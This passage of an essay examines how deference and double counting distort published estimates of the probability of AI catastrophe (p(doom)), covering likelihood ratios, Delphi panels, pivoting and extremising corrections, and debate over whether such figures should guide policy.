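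Asking people whose views they rely on works only if they trace their opinion back far enough. Each of Gaensbauer's dozen acquaintances could have named a different well-informed friend without revealing that the claim came from Hassabis. People also may not answer at all. Gaensbauer complained in 2022 that those he asked about their timelines often wouldn't say whom they were relying on.

Asking people whom they defer to also misses those who shift their views away from a source's. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's post, called this "anti-deference". If the AI critic Gary Marcus says that current methods can't lead to AGI, people who distrust him may become more confident that AGI is near. Their forecasts depend on his opinion, but they wouldn't list him as someone they defer to.

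### Sharing evidence instead of conclusions

Salamon and Rayhawk proposed a different remedy in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, the source of the Jane and James coin-flip example. They wanted people to tell each other how strongly their evidence supports each possibility, rather than their final credences.

They illustrate the advantage with an acquaintance called Jack. You think Jack is exceptionally trustworthy, and a friend thinks he is only moderately so. If your friend knows Jack well, you should lower your opinion of Jack. But if your friend met Jack once, was impressed, and settled on "moderately" only because most people aren't exceptional, you should raise your opinion, even though your friend's verdict is the same.

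In 2026 the LessWrong essayist who wanted to be counted at 100% revived the proposal and applied it to AI risk, using an invented pessimist named Gloomer as an example. Gloomer starts out 99% sure that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, only because he has a gloomy temperament. He then learns of a promising technique for making AI safe and drops to 90%. His odds of extinction have fallen from 99 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the news was 11 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't.

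Suppose Marta, whose own estimate is 40%, hasn't heard of the technique. If Gloomer tells her only his conclusion and she averages it with hers, she rises to 65%. If he tells her about the technique and she agrees with him about its strength, she divides her odds by 11:

2/3 × 1/11 = 2/33

This is a probability of 5.7%. Gloomer's conclusion would have alarmed her, but his evidence is very reassuring.

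The exchange also shows when someone has deferred. If Marta has merely copied Omar's credence, she has to report a ratio of 1, which means she has no evidence of her own.

But a likelihood ratio is harder to separate from the rest of a person's views than it appears in the Gloomer example. Gloomer finds the technique only moderately reassuring because he expects that people will fail at the rest of the problem or that something else will kill everyone. Someone who thinks the rest is easy would give the same news a much higher ratio. It also isn't obvious where a starting point ends and evidence begins. Marta can safely ignore Gloomer's temperament, but a real pessimist's starting point may include years of experience with software that failed in unexpected ways.

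It is also hard to tell whether someone is good at judging likelihood ratios. We can check a forecaster's calibration against what happens, but there is no such simple check on a claim that one essay is worth a factor of 3. *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* proposes a calibration game, along with standard ratios for common kinds of evidence, such as experimental papers of a given quality. It also raises the concern that pieces of evidence are often correlated, and the question of whether people could report only the strength of the new part.

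Two unrelated essays that each triple the odds would together take Marta and Omar from 10% to 50%. But if Omar's essay mostly repeats Marta's, it might multiply the odds by only 1.2 for someone who has already read hers, and the two essays together would support 29%. To find that 1.2, Marta and Omar have to compare the essays rather than just exchange two numbers.

People can also mislead each other by choosing which evidence to share. Suppose Jane flips her coin ten times, gets four heads, and mentions only the heads. Four heads alone are about five times as likely from the biased coin as from a fair one, but all ten flips are about 13 times as likely from a fair coin. In the same way, the product of the ratios shared on a forum of worried people could be far too high even if everyone reported theirs honestly.

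### Collecting answers before people talk

If a journalist can't get people to report their impressions after a discussion, she can ask for them beforehand. *EA Concepts*, a draft guide for newcomers to effective altruism, illustrates why the order matters with two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max. Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and says so. Max's impression was 80%, but he averages it with Aaron's and announces 70%. Aaron then averages that with his own 60% and gets 65%. If Max had told Aaron 80%, both would have reached 70%.

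One commenter on the draft observed that people widely agree with this principle but rarely follow it. The reply suggested a stock phrase for pausing a conversation so that everyone can say what they thought at the start. In a group, having people write down their answers before anyone speaks is more reliable.

In the Delphi technique, an organiser sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately. The experts then see a summary of the answers and can revise their own over one or more further rounds. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends the technique for estimating how likely various dangers are, with panels ranging from a handful of experts to more than a hundred. It also warns that expert forecasts are especially unreliable for unprecedented events, a problem that answering separately does not fix.

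Only the first round of a Delphi exercise is free of the panel's influence. Later rounds encourage people to agree, so publishing only the final average may bring back the double counting that the first round avoided. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a version in which language models serve as the experts. Each model gives a probability, receives feedback on the panel's answers, and answers again until the panel agrees or runs out of rounds. The final average gives more weight to models whose answers varied less between rounds.

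Under that rule, a panellist who answers 40%, 30% and 30% gets a tenth of the weight of one who answers 40%, 39% and 40%. This limits the influence of panellists who drift towards the group, but it penalises those who correct a mistake just as much. On a panel of language models, those that learnt from much of the same text may also make the same mistakes without seeing one another's answers.

It would be better to keep every answer and ask why any of them changed. Suppose Marta writes down 40% before the meeting, revises to 30% when an expert points out the flaw in her argument, and revises to 10% when she hears the experts' estimates. The journalist should use the 30%, which reflects the correction to her argument but not her deference to the experts. Averaging it with the experts' answers gives 9.2%. Marta can still act on her 10%, so she loses nothing by answering privately first. Estimize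 has required its users to do this since its experiment with Da and Huang.

Organisers can also reward people for giving reasons, as they did in the Persuasion Tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, so each group's final forecasts probably contain little deference to the other. But forecasters may have deferred a good deal to others in their own group, or to people outside the tournament whose opinions they already knew.

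The main limit of private answers in general is that Marta remembers what she has been reading for months, even if an organiser stops her from hearing the other respondents for an hour. So the organiser still has to ask her explicitly for her independent impression.

Another approach is to pay people for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own answer. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, works out how they should respond. Suppose five people are predicting how many heads a coin will produce in 100 flips. All five have seen the same ten flips, with five heads, and one of them, Ruth, has privately seen another ten, with seven heads. Based only on the flips she has seen, her best estimate is 60. The other four will say 50, so the average will be only 52 if she says 60. She has to say 100 to bring the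 average to 60.

In Peker's experiments, people with private evidence exaggerated in this way on average. The exaggeration was not significant in small groups where only the most accurate person won a prize. Nobody can run such a payment scheme for AI catastrophe, because there is no result to base payments on. If Ruth's 100 were a p(doom), it would badly mislead anyone who read it as her credence.

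### Working backwards from a deferential answer

Often the journalist has only an old quotation and no chance to ask the speaker anything. If she knows whom the speaker deferred to and how far, she can try to remove the deference. Let I be the speaker's impression, S the source's number, and d the weight the speaker gave to the source. With linear pooling, the reported number R is

R = dS + (1 − d)I

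and solving for the impression gives

I = (R − dS) / (1 − d)

Suppose a speaker says 15% and was deferring to someone who says 5%. The table shows the independent impression this implies, and the one it implies if the speaker averaged log-odds instead.

| Weight on the source (d) | Impression, if they averaged probabilities | Impression, if they averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 23% |
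| 0.5 | 25% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 75% |

The same 15% could come from someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or from someone who thinks it is 75% likely. The speaker probably doesn't know which kind of averaging they did, and may never have thought of d as a number. Rounding makes the problem worse, because the formula multiplies any error in R by 1/(1 − d). If the speaker's 15% meant something between 13% and 17%, then with d = 0.7 the first method gives anything from 32% to 45%.

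The formula works well when the journalist knows d. In Nadia's group, nine people reported 27.5% after moving halfway to her 50%, so the journalist can recover their impressions of 5% and the correct average of 9.5%. If she wrongly thinks they gave Nadia 40% of the weight, she gets impressions of 12.5% and an average of 16%, which is still much closer to 9.5% than the uncorrected 30% is. If she thinks they gave Nadia 60%, she gets impressions of −6%. A probability can't be negative, so she can tell that 60% is too high.

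She could estimate d by asking the speaker what they would have said if the source had given a different number. If the speaker would have said 22.5% had the source said 20% instead of 5%, then a change of 15 points in S moves R by 7.5 points, and d is 0.5. But if the speaker is available to answer that question, she could simply ask for their impression.

For people who can't be asked, a typical value of d might help. One of Clarke's readers suggested an experiment that would measure how people update by asking them how likely a claim is, showing them someone else's estimate, and asking again. The results would show how far people usually move when they hear an opinion on AI, but not how far a particular scientist moved before giving an interview. A plausible range for d also still leaves a very wide range of impressions, as the table shows.

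### Asking people to predict each other's answers

Some statistical methods don't require knowing who deferred to whom. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask each person for their own best estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. They use the gap between the two to gauge how much the group's average relies on information that everybody has.

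Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Everyone in a large crowd has seen the same sample of flips, half of which were heads, and each person has also seen a private sample of the same size. The private samples average 70% heads, so the crowd's best estimates average 60%, halfway between the two. This is too low because the shared sample lowers everyone's estimate.

Each person then predicts what the others will say. They know that the others saw the shared sample, but can only guess what was in the others' private samples. Their best guess is that those samples match their own estimate, which is 60% on average. So they predict that the others will answer halfway between 50% and 60%, or 55%. The predictions are closer to the shared information than the answers are, which shows that the private evidence supports a higher estimate than the shared information does.

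Palley and Soll call their method pivoting. Its simplest version, the minimal pivot, moves the average answer away from the average prediction by the size of the gap:

corrected average = 2 × average answer − average prediction

Here that gives 2 × 60% − 55%, or 65%. This is the recovery formula with d = 0.5, the average answer as R, and the average prediction as S.

The correction is still too small. In theory, the five-point gap should be divided by the product of the share of people who have private information and the weight they give it. Everyone in this crowd has private information and gives it half the weight, so the correction should be 5/0.5, or ten points, which brings the average to 70%. In practice, nobody knows these two quantities, but neither can be more than 1, so the correction should be at least as large as the gap.

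Joseph Rilling, who wrote *Neutral Pivoting*, therefore recommends adding the gap twice, and calls the result the neutral pivot. He proves that in a large crowd that fits the model, no correction bigger than this is sure to do at least as well as the plain average whatever the two unknown quantities are. He also tested both versions on twelve sets of data, including Palley and Soll's. These are some of the reductions in typical error compared with a plain average:

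| What people estimated | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin, everyone with private flips | 29% | 30% |
| Prices of groceries | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
| Winners of basketball games, round of 64 | 1% | 1% |

The neutral pivot beat the plain average on all twelve, but only ten of the differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. The coins gave the largest gain in this table, but the researchers had arranged the information in that experiment to fit the model. An unrepeatable event that people have read about in many different places is more like a basketball game, where pivoting hardly helped.

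Low probabilities cause another problem for the minimal pivot. In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, people's answers and predictions both tended to drift towards 50%, perhaps because they expected coins to be fair. The minimal pivot helped most when the true figure was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%. It can also give impossible results. If a group's average p(doom) is 4% and its members guess that it is 10%, the minimal pivot is −2%. Rilling replaces such results with zero, which for p(doom) would mean that a catastrophe is impossible.

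Another method he tested, Peker's "surprising overshoot", can't produce a negative number. It uses the share of people who guess too high when they predict the group's average. If 70% of them do, the truth is probably lower than the crowd thinks, so the method takes the 30th percentile of the group's answers. It beat the plain average on 11 of the 12 sets.

Pivoting can in principle correct for deference too. Suppose a group's impressions average 25%, but everyone knows a survey figure of 5% and moves halfway to it, so their answers average 15%. If they realise that the others have deferred to the same survey, they might predict an average of 10%, and the neutral pivot would recover the 25%. But if they assume that other people think as they do, they'll predict 15%, and pivoting will leave the average at 15%.

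### Pushing an average towards 0 or 1

Forecasters use a simpler correction, called extremising, to make up for the private evidence that averaging dilutes. They move the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. One common method multiplies the average log-odds by a number greater than 1.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows when extremising makes sense. In its example, someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed one. Two forecasters each see the chosen coin land heads, so each puts the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined answer should still be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it should be 4/5, which is what doubling the average log-odds gives. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so nobody can tell from their forecasts alone whether to extremise.

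Extremising has improved group forecasts of international events, as Satopää and colleagues note. Forecasters answer many such questions and soon learn the outcomes, so an organiser can use the results to work out how much to extremise. She can't do that for p(doom). If her respondents have been copying each other, their close agreement may tempt her to extremise a lot when she shouldn't do it at all.

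For p(doom), extremising can also move the average the wrong way. Suppose Marta and Omar both say 10%. Doubling the log-odds takes their average down to 1.2%. But suppose that they both started at 1% and that each found separate evidence of danger, strong enough to raise the odds elevenfold. Their combined evidence then supports

1/99 × 11 × 11 = 1.22

or 55%. Extremising treats any figure below 50% as evidence of safety, although these two people had become more worried. To choose the right direction, the organiser has to know where people started.

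### Has anyone corrected a p(doom)?

Forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament predicted each other's answers, which is the kind of data pivoting needs, but the organisers used these predictions to judge the forecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the forecast probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 0.4% among the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' answers best and 7% among the fifth who predicted them worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors may understand their opponents' arguments best.

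Pivoting would instead use the predictions to correct an average. If superforecasters expected their group's average to be higher than it was, the correction would lower it, and vice versa. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI risk corrected this way.

The timing of the predictions would matter a great deal, because people who have already seen the group's average can repeat it when asked to predict it. The gap then disappears however much information they share. The same could happen in a new survey of AI researchers, because many of them already know the last one's results.

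## Which number should guide decisions and policy?

Marta can give the journalist both 40% and 10%, but when she has to act she needs a single number. Which one she should use depends on what she is deciding.

### Choosing for oneself

Suppose Marta is deciding whether to put a bonus into her pension. If she lives to draw the pension, the money will be worth 25% more to her than if she spends it now. If an AI catastrophe comes first, it will be worth nothing. Saving is the better choice if

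(1 − p) × 1.25 > 1

which means that p has to be below 20%. At 40% she should spend the bonus, and at 10% she should save it. She should use the 10%, because what matters is whether she will be around to need the money, and she thinks the five experts' opinion is good evidence about that.

Aird wrote in his 2021 note that his all-things-considered belief guides his research and career decisions. A commenter replied that people understand their own reasoning better than that of the people they defer to. For example, Marta might take a job in AI safety because an expert she trusts thinks AI is dangerous, and later learn that he considers that kind of job useless. Because of this risk, she has good reason to ask the expert more questions before acting, but she should still take his view into account.

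In a footnote to *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis suggests that it may be better to wait a while before making a large, irreversible decision such as changing career, even after one's credence has moved far enough to justify it. Marta's estimate fell from 40% to 10% after one round of conversations, so it could easily move again.

### Choosing what to research

If everybody adopted the consensus, nobody would find the evidence that shows when the consensus is wrong. Lewis accepts this objection to modesty and compares it to the point that index funds rely on other investors to work out what shares are worth. His answer is to keep both numbers. A researcher can build her own model, argue that the experts are mistaken, and still think she is probably the one who is wrong. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach conclusions about the economy without regard to the consensus,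 but says that if he were made dictator he should implement the consensus policy.

An invented example shows what a community can gain from this. Ten researchers are looking for a way to make advanced AI safe. They all agree that the solution has an 80% chance of lying in approach A and a 20% chance of lying in approach B. Anyone who works on the right approach has a 30% chance of finding the solution, whatever the others do. If all ten work on A, the chance that somebody succeeds is

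0.8 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 78%

If seven work on A and three on B, it is

0.8 × (1 − 0.7⁷) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.7³) = 87%

The three people working on B don't have to believe in it. The first person to try B raises the chance of success by 6 percentage points, while the tenth person to try A raises it by only 1. So a researcher can choose B based only on her all-things-considered credence, as long as she knows what the other nine are doing.

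Often she won't know, and then she can reasonably follow her own impression instead. The commenter on Aird's note argued that if everyone does this, the community will spread its work across ideas in roughly the same proportions as its members' impressions. Aird objected that people also differ in their skills. If Alice thinks one problem matters most but is much better suited to the problem Bob favours, and Bob is better suited to hers, they may both prefer to swap.

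Lewis doubts that many people can spend a career on an idea they think is probably a dead end. Those who do groundbreaking research may have to be overconfident, which he regards as a drawback to minimize rather than something to celebrate. He imagines a partnership in which eccentric people come up with ideas and more sober people judge them.

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, also thinks people learn faster when they pursue different ideas, but he makes an exception for actions that one party can take alone, undoing everyone else's restraint. Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether it is safe to release the same kind of AI system. It isn't safe, but each company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them releases it. A company whose own analysis favours release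 should therefore ask why the other nine are holding back.

### Combining an adviser with a survey

A policymaker who combines other people's numbers has to know what each one already contains. Suppose a government committee is considering an AI safety programme. It has a survey with a median of 5%, and an adviser whose independent impression is 25%. The adviser has given the survey half the weight and reports 15%. The committee trusts the adviser and the survey equally, so it averages their figures:

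(15% + 5%) / 2 = 10%

The survey already has half the weight in the adviser's 15%, so it has 75% of the weight in the committee's result, although the committee meant to give it 50%. If the adviser had reported 25%, the committee would have arrived at 15%.

Whether this matters depends on the cost of the programme. Suppose it would remove a tenth of the risk, and the committee values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion. The expected benefit is then

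p × 0.1 × $100 trillion

which comes to $1 trillion at 10% and $1.5 trillion at 15%.

| Cost of the programme | Probability at which it breaks even | Recommendation at 10% | Recommendation at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 5% | Approve | Approve |
| $1.2 trillion | 12% | Reject | Approve |
| $2 trillion | 20% | Reject | Reject |

The double counting changes the recommendation only if the programme costs between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion. This range widens with more advisers. If three advisers have impressions of 25% and each moves halfway to the survey figure, an equal average of their adjusted figures and the survey figure is 12.5%, when it should be 20%. The committee would then wrongly reject any programme costing between $1.25 trillion and $2 trillion. If the advisers' impressions were lower than the survey figure, the committee would spend too much.

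With a single adviser, the committee could also have reached 15% by adopting the adviser's figure unchanged, because that figure already combines the impression and the survey in the proportions the committee wanted. The committee's mistake was to combine them a second time.

The committee also needs to know how much the programme would reduce the risk, which p(doom) doesn't tell it. Suppose two advisers both put p(doom) at 15%, but one expects the programme to cut it to 2% and the other to 14%. On the committee's valuation, the programme is worth $13 trillion if the first adviser is right and $1 trillion if the second is, a far larger difference than the one caused by deference. A footnote on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures for a similar reason. It recommends giving a separate probability for each of several ways society might respond, because someone who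 thinks people can't prevent a catastrophe holds a very different view from someone who thinks they can but won't.

### The epistemic prisoner's dilemma

An adviser who foresees the committee's mistake has a reason not to defer at all. Tomasik describes this situation as a sort of epistemic prisoner's dilemma. Alice thinks there are about 180 countries, and Bob thinks there are about 210. If both moved to the middle, they would say 195, the number of independent states the US State Department recognises. But Alice stays at 180. If Bob moves to 195 anyway, his own belief improves, but their joint decisions will reflect the average of 180 and 195, or 187.5. If he stays at 210, their joint decisions will reflect 195.

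Alice's estimate has 75% of the weight in the joint figure of 187.5, just as the survey had 75% of the weight in the committee's 10%. The survey got that much weight because a published figure doesn't change in response to other people's estimates. But Bob should keep his own estimate only if he thinks he is about as reliable as Alice. If the right answer were 180, Bob's move towards her estimate would have improved the joint decision.

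Tomasik says this is one reason he sometimes makes stronger statements than he believes. Doing so can preserve his influence on a joint decision, but it misleads anyone who takes the statement for his credence. Others can also exaggerate. If Bob says 240 to pull the average up to 210, Alice can say 150 to bring it back to 195, and then neither figure is useful to a third person. Bob can avoid this by labelling his numbers. He can believe 195 and tell whoever does the averaging that his own impression was 210.

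*The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2009 LessWrong post by MBlume, poses an earlier puzzle with the same name, in which people lose by acting on their separate impressions. You and a colleague are doctors facing an epidemic without any drugs. You are more than 99% sure that it is malaria, and your colleague is more than 99% sure that it is bird flu. Someone offers you either 5,000 units of malaria drugs or 10,000 units of bird flu drugs. In another room, your colleague can have either 5,000 units of bird flu drugs or 10,000 units of malaria drugs.

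| What the doctors take | Useful units if it is malaria | Useful units if it is bird flu |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes the drug they believe in | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Each takes the drug the other believes in | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both take malaria drugs | 15,000 | 0 |
| Both take bird flu drugs | 0 | 15,000 |

The village gets 5,000 useful units if you each act on your own diagnosis, but it would certainly get 10,000 if you each took the drug you consider worthless. Yet by your own diagnosis, taking the malaria drugs gives the village a better result whatever your colleague does, and some of MBlume's readers said they would take them.

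MBlume thought the doctors should really share their evidence and agree on a probability. If they can't, they should at least cooperate. But deference can solve the problem even if they don't trust each other to keep an agreement. Taking the bird flu drugs is better for you in expectation if

10,000 × (1 − p) > 5,000 × p

where p is your credence in malaria, and this holds whenever p is below two thirds. If each doctor regards the other as equally reliable and moves to about 50%, each will choose the larger package without any promise from the other. The trap therefore closes only on people who remain very sure of themselves after hearing that a colleague disagrees.

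People who disagree about AI could face a similar problem if some pay for campaigns to slow it down and others for campaigns to speed it up. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of gun control take some of the money they would spend cancelling each other out and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that did this, and suggested that each side may be too confident that its own money achieves more.

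Compromise also does harm if it stops people from looking for the answer. The doctors have to choose drugs once, and their disagreement over the choice doesn't help the patients. But it would still be worth having each doctor keep testing patients for the disease he or she suspects. Similarly, Tomasik's ideal is for people to hold roughly uniform beliefs but still argue for ideas they want others to explore, even ones that are probably wrong.

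### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The committee's calculation assumes that 5%, 15% and 25% all have some value as evidence. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to companies. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that no current estimate of extinction risk can provide one.

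An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to justify an estimate this way. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that extrapolating from the people AI has killed so far would probably produce a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current technology and not the future systems people worry about.

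That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so low that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't distinguish them from zero on the published graph.

They also doubt that a track record could show whom to trust. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The perfect forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These totals are so large partly because the two answer different questions, few of which have true probabilities below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all with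 true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough under the first rule. Organisers could run a test of that size, although skill at predicting ordinary rare events might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. They think that people worried about AI are more likely to go into forecasting as well as AI safety, and that stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. They add that scoring rules penalize underestimates of rare events more than overestimates, so an unsure forecaster does best to give a figure near the top of their range. This last reason is weak because, as their own footnote explains, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% should say 2.55%, which is also the figure the committee needs to calculate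 an expected benefit.

In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Liron Shapira dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology. This criticism doesn't address their argument, because they largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events. They claim only that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too poorly supported to justify policy. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare and distant events can be useful for policy. According to the EA Forum's summary of her post, one advantage is that they help identify who consistently makes accurate predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this for nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on employment, so it doesn't settle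 the argument about extinction.

A reader of their essay made a better objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it is likely to increase the danger, as they claim. A committee that turns down the $1.2 trillion programme on cost grounds is also acting as if the risk were below 12%, whether or not it names a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. This argument works well against bans, but less well against a programme that only costs money.

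They recommend policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The committee can partly follow this advice without choosing a number. The median estimates were 0.38% among the tournament's superforecasters, 3% among its AI experts and 25% among the people invited to the 2026 safety summit. On the committee's assumptions, the programme is worth $38 billion at the lowest of these and $2.5 trillion at the highest. If it costs less than $38 billion, it is worth more than it costs on every group's estimate. The committee has to decide whom to believe only if it costs more.

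### Would labelling the numbers help?

Labelling each estimate as an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence would answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. They warn that where there is little evidence, forecasters may start from the published medians and change them only slightly, so estimates converge without anyone having learnt much. This may partly explain why the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters were closer together in 2026 than in 2022. But the published results don't separate the two kinds of number, so the cause could also be new evidence or the change of panels. If the same people had given both numbers each time, and only their all-things-considered credences had converged, anchoring or deference would be the likely explanation.

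Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and labelling a number as an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence is a small step in that direction. An independent impression is easier to justify to the public, because its reasons are about AI and a sceptic can examine them. An all-things-considered credence rests partly on other people's opinions, which won't persuade anyone who doesn't trust those people.

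But labelling an estimate doesn't improve the evidence behind it. Marta's 40% is an honest independent impression, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still call it a guess because it rests on a rough model and a handful of past cases. Labels could even strengthen their case. If 80 of a survey's 100 respondents said they had no impression of their own and were repeating what they had heard, a policymaker would learn that the headline figure rested on 20 people's judgement.

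### Should people ask for p(doom) at all?

Some of the people most closely associated with AI risk dislike being asked for their probability of an AI catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the question unhelpful, and suggests asking instead for the minimum policy necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, has said that he hates being asked.

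Asking about policy is useful because people who can't agree on a probability sometimes agree on what to do. But Yudkowsky's wording of the question has problems. Readers who discussed it asked whether he meant a single government's policy or a treaty. They also pointed out that several measures might work together even if none was enough alone, and that most policies reduce a risk without removing it. One reader compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. People can also defer to others about policy as easily as they can about probabilities.

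The footnote on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* also raises the worry that p(doom) encourages fatalism. If many people give high numbers because they expect governments to do nothing, and listeners conclude that nothing can be done, the predictions may help cause the outcome they describe. This effect is small for most speakers, because their own choices barely change the risk. It matters much more when the speaker heads a government or an AI company, since other leaders may take the number as a sign of what the speaker intends to do.

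According to the same footnote, people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "like baseball cards", even though even 5% should cause extreme alarm. People disagree about what counts as alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose number was about a thousand times lower.

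Shapira defends the question as a quick way to find out whether two people disagree enormously. His example is a debate on his show between the physicist Max Tegmark, who gave more than 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who gave less than 0.1%. Shapira thought their disagreement over policy became much clearer once they had given these numbers. Their odds differed by a factor of at least 9,000, compared with a factor of six between Marta's two numbers, so it hardly mattered which kind of number either man gave. Other defenders add that AI safety researchers can seem cheerful, and describe the risk only as "high", until someone asks them for a figure.

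The label matters more for guests whose two numbers fall on opposite sides of Shapira's 10% line. Liam Robins, a guest in 2025, would have counted as worried on his first number, about 38%, and as a sceptic on his second, about 3%.
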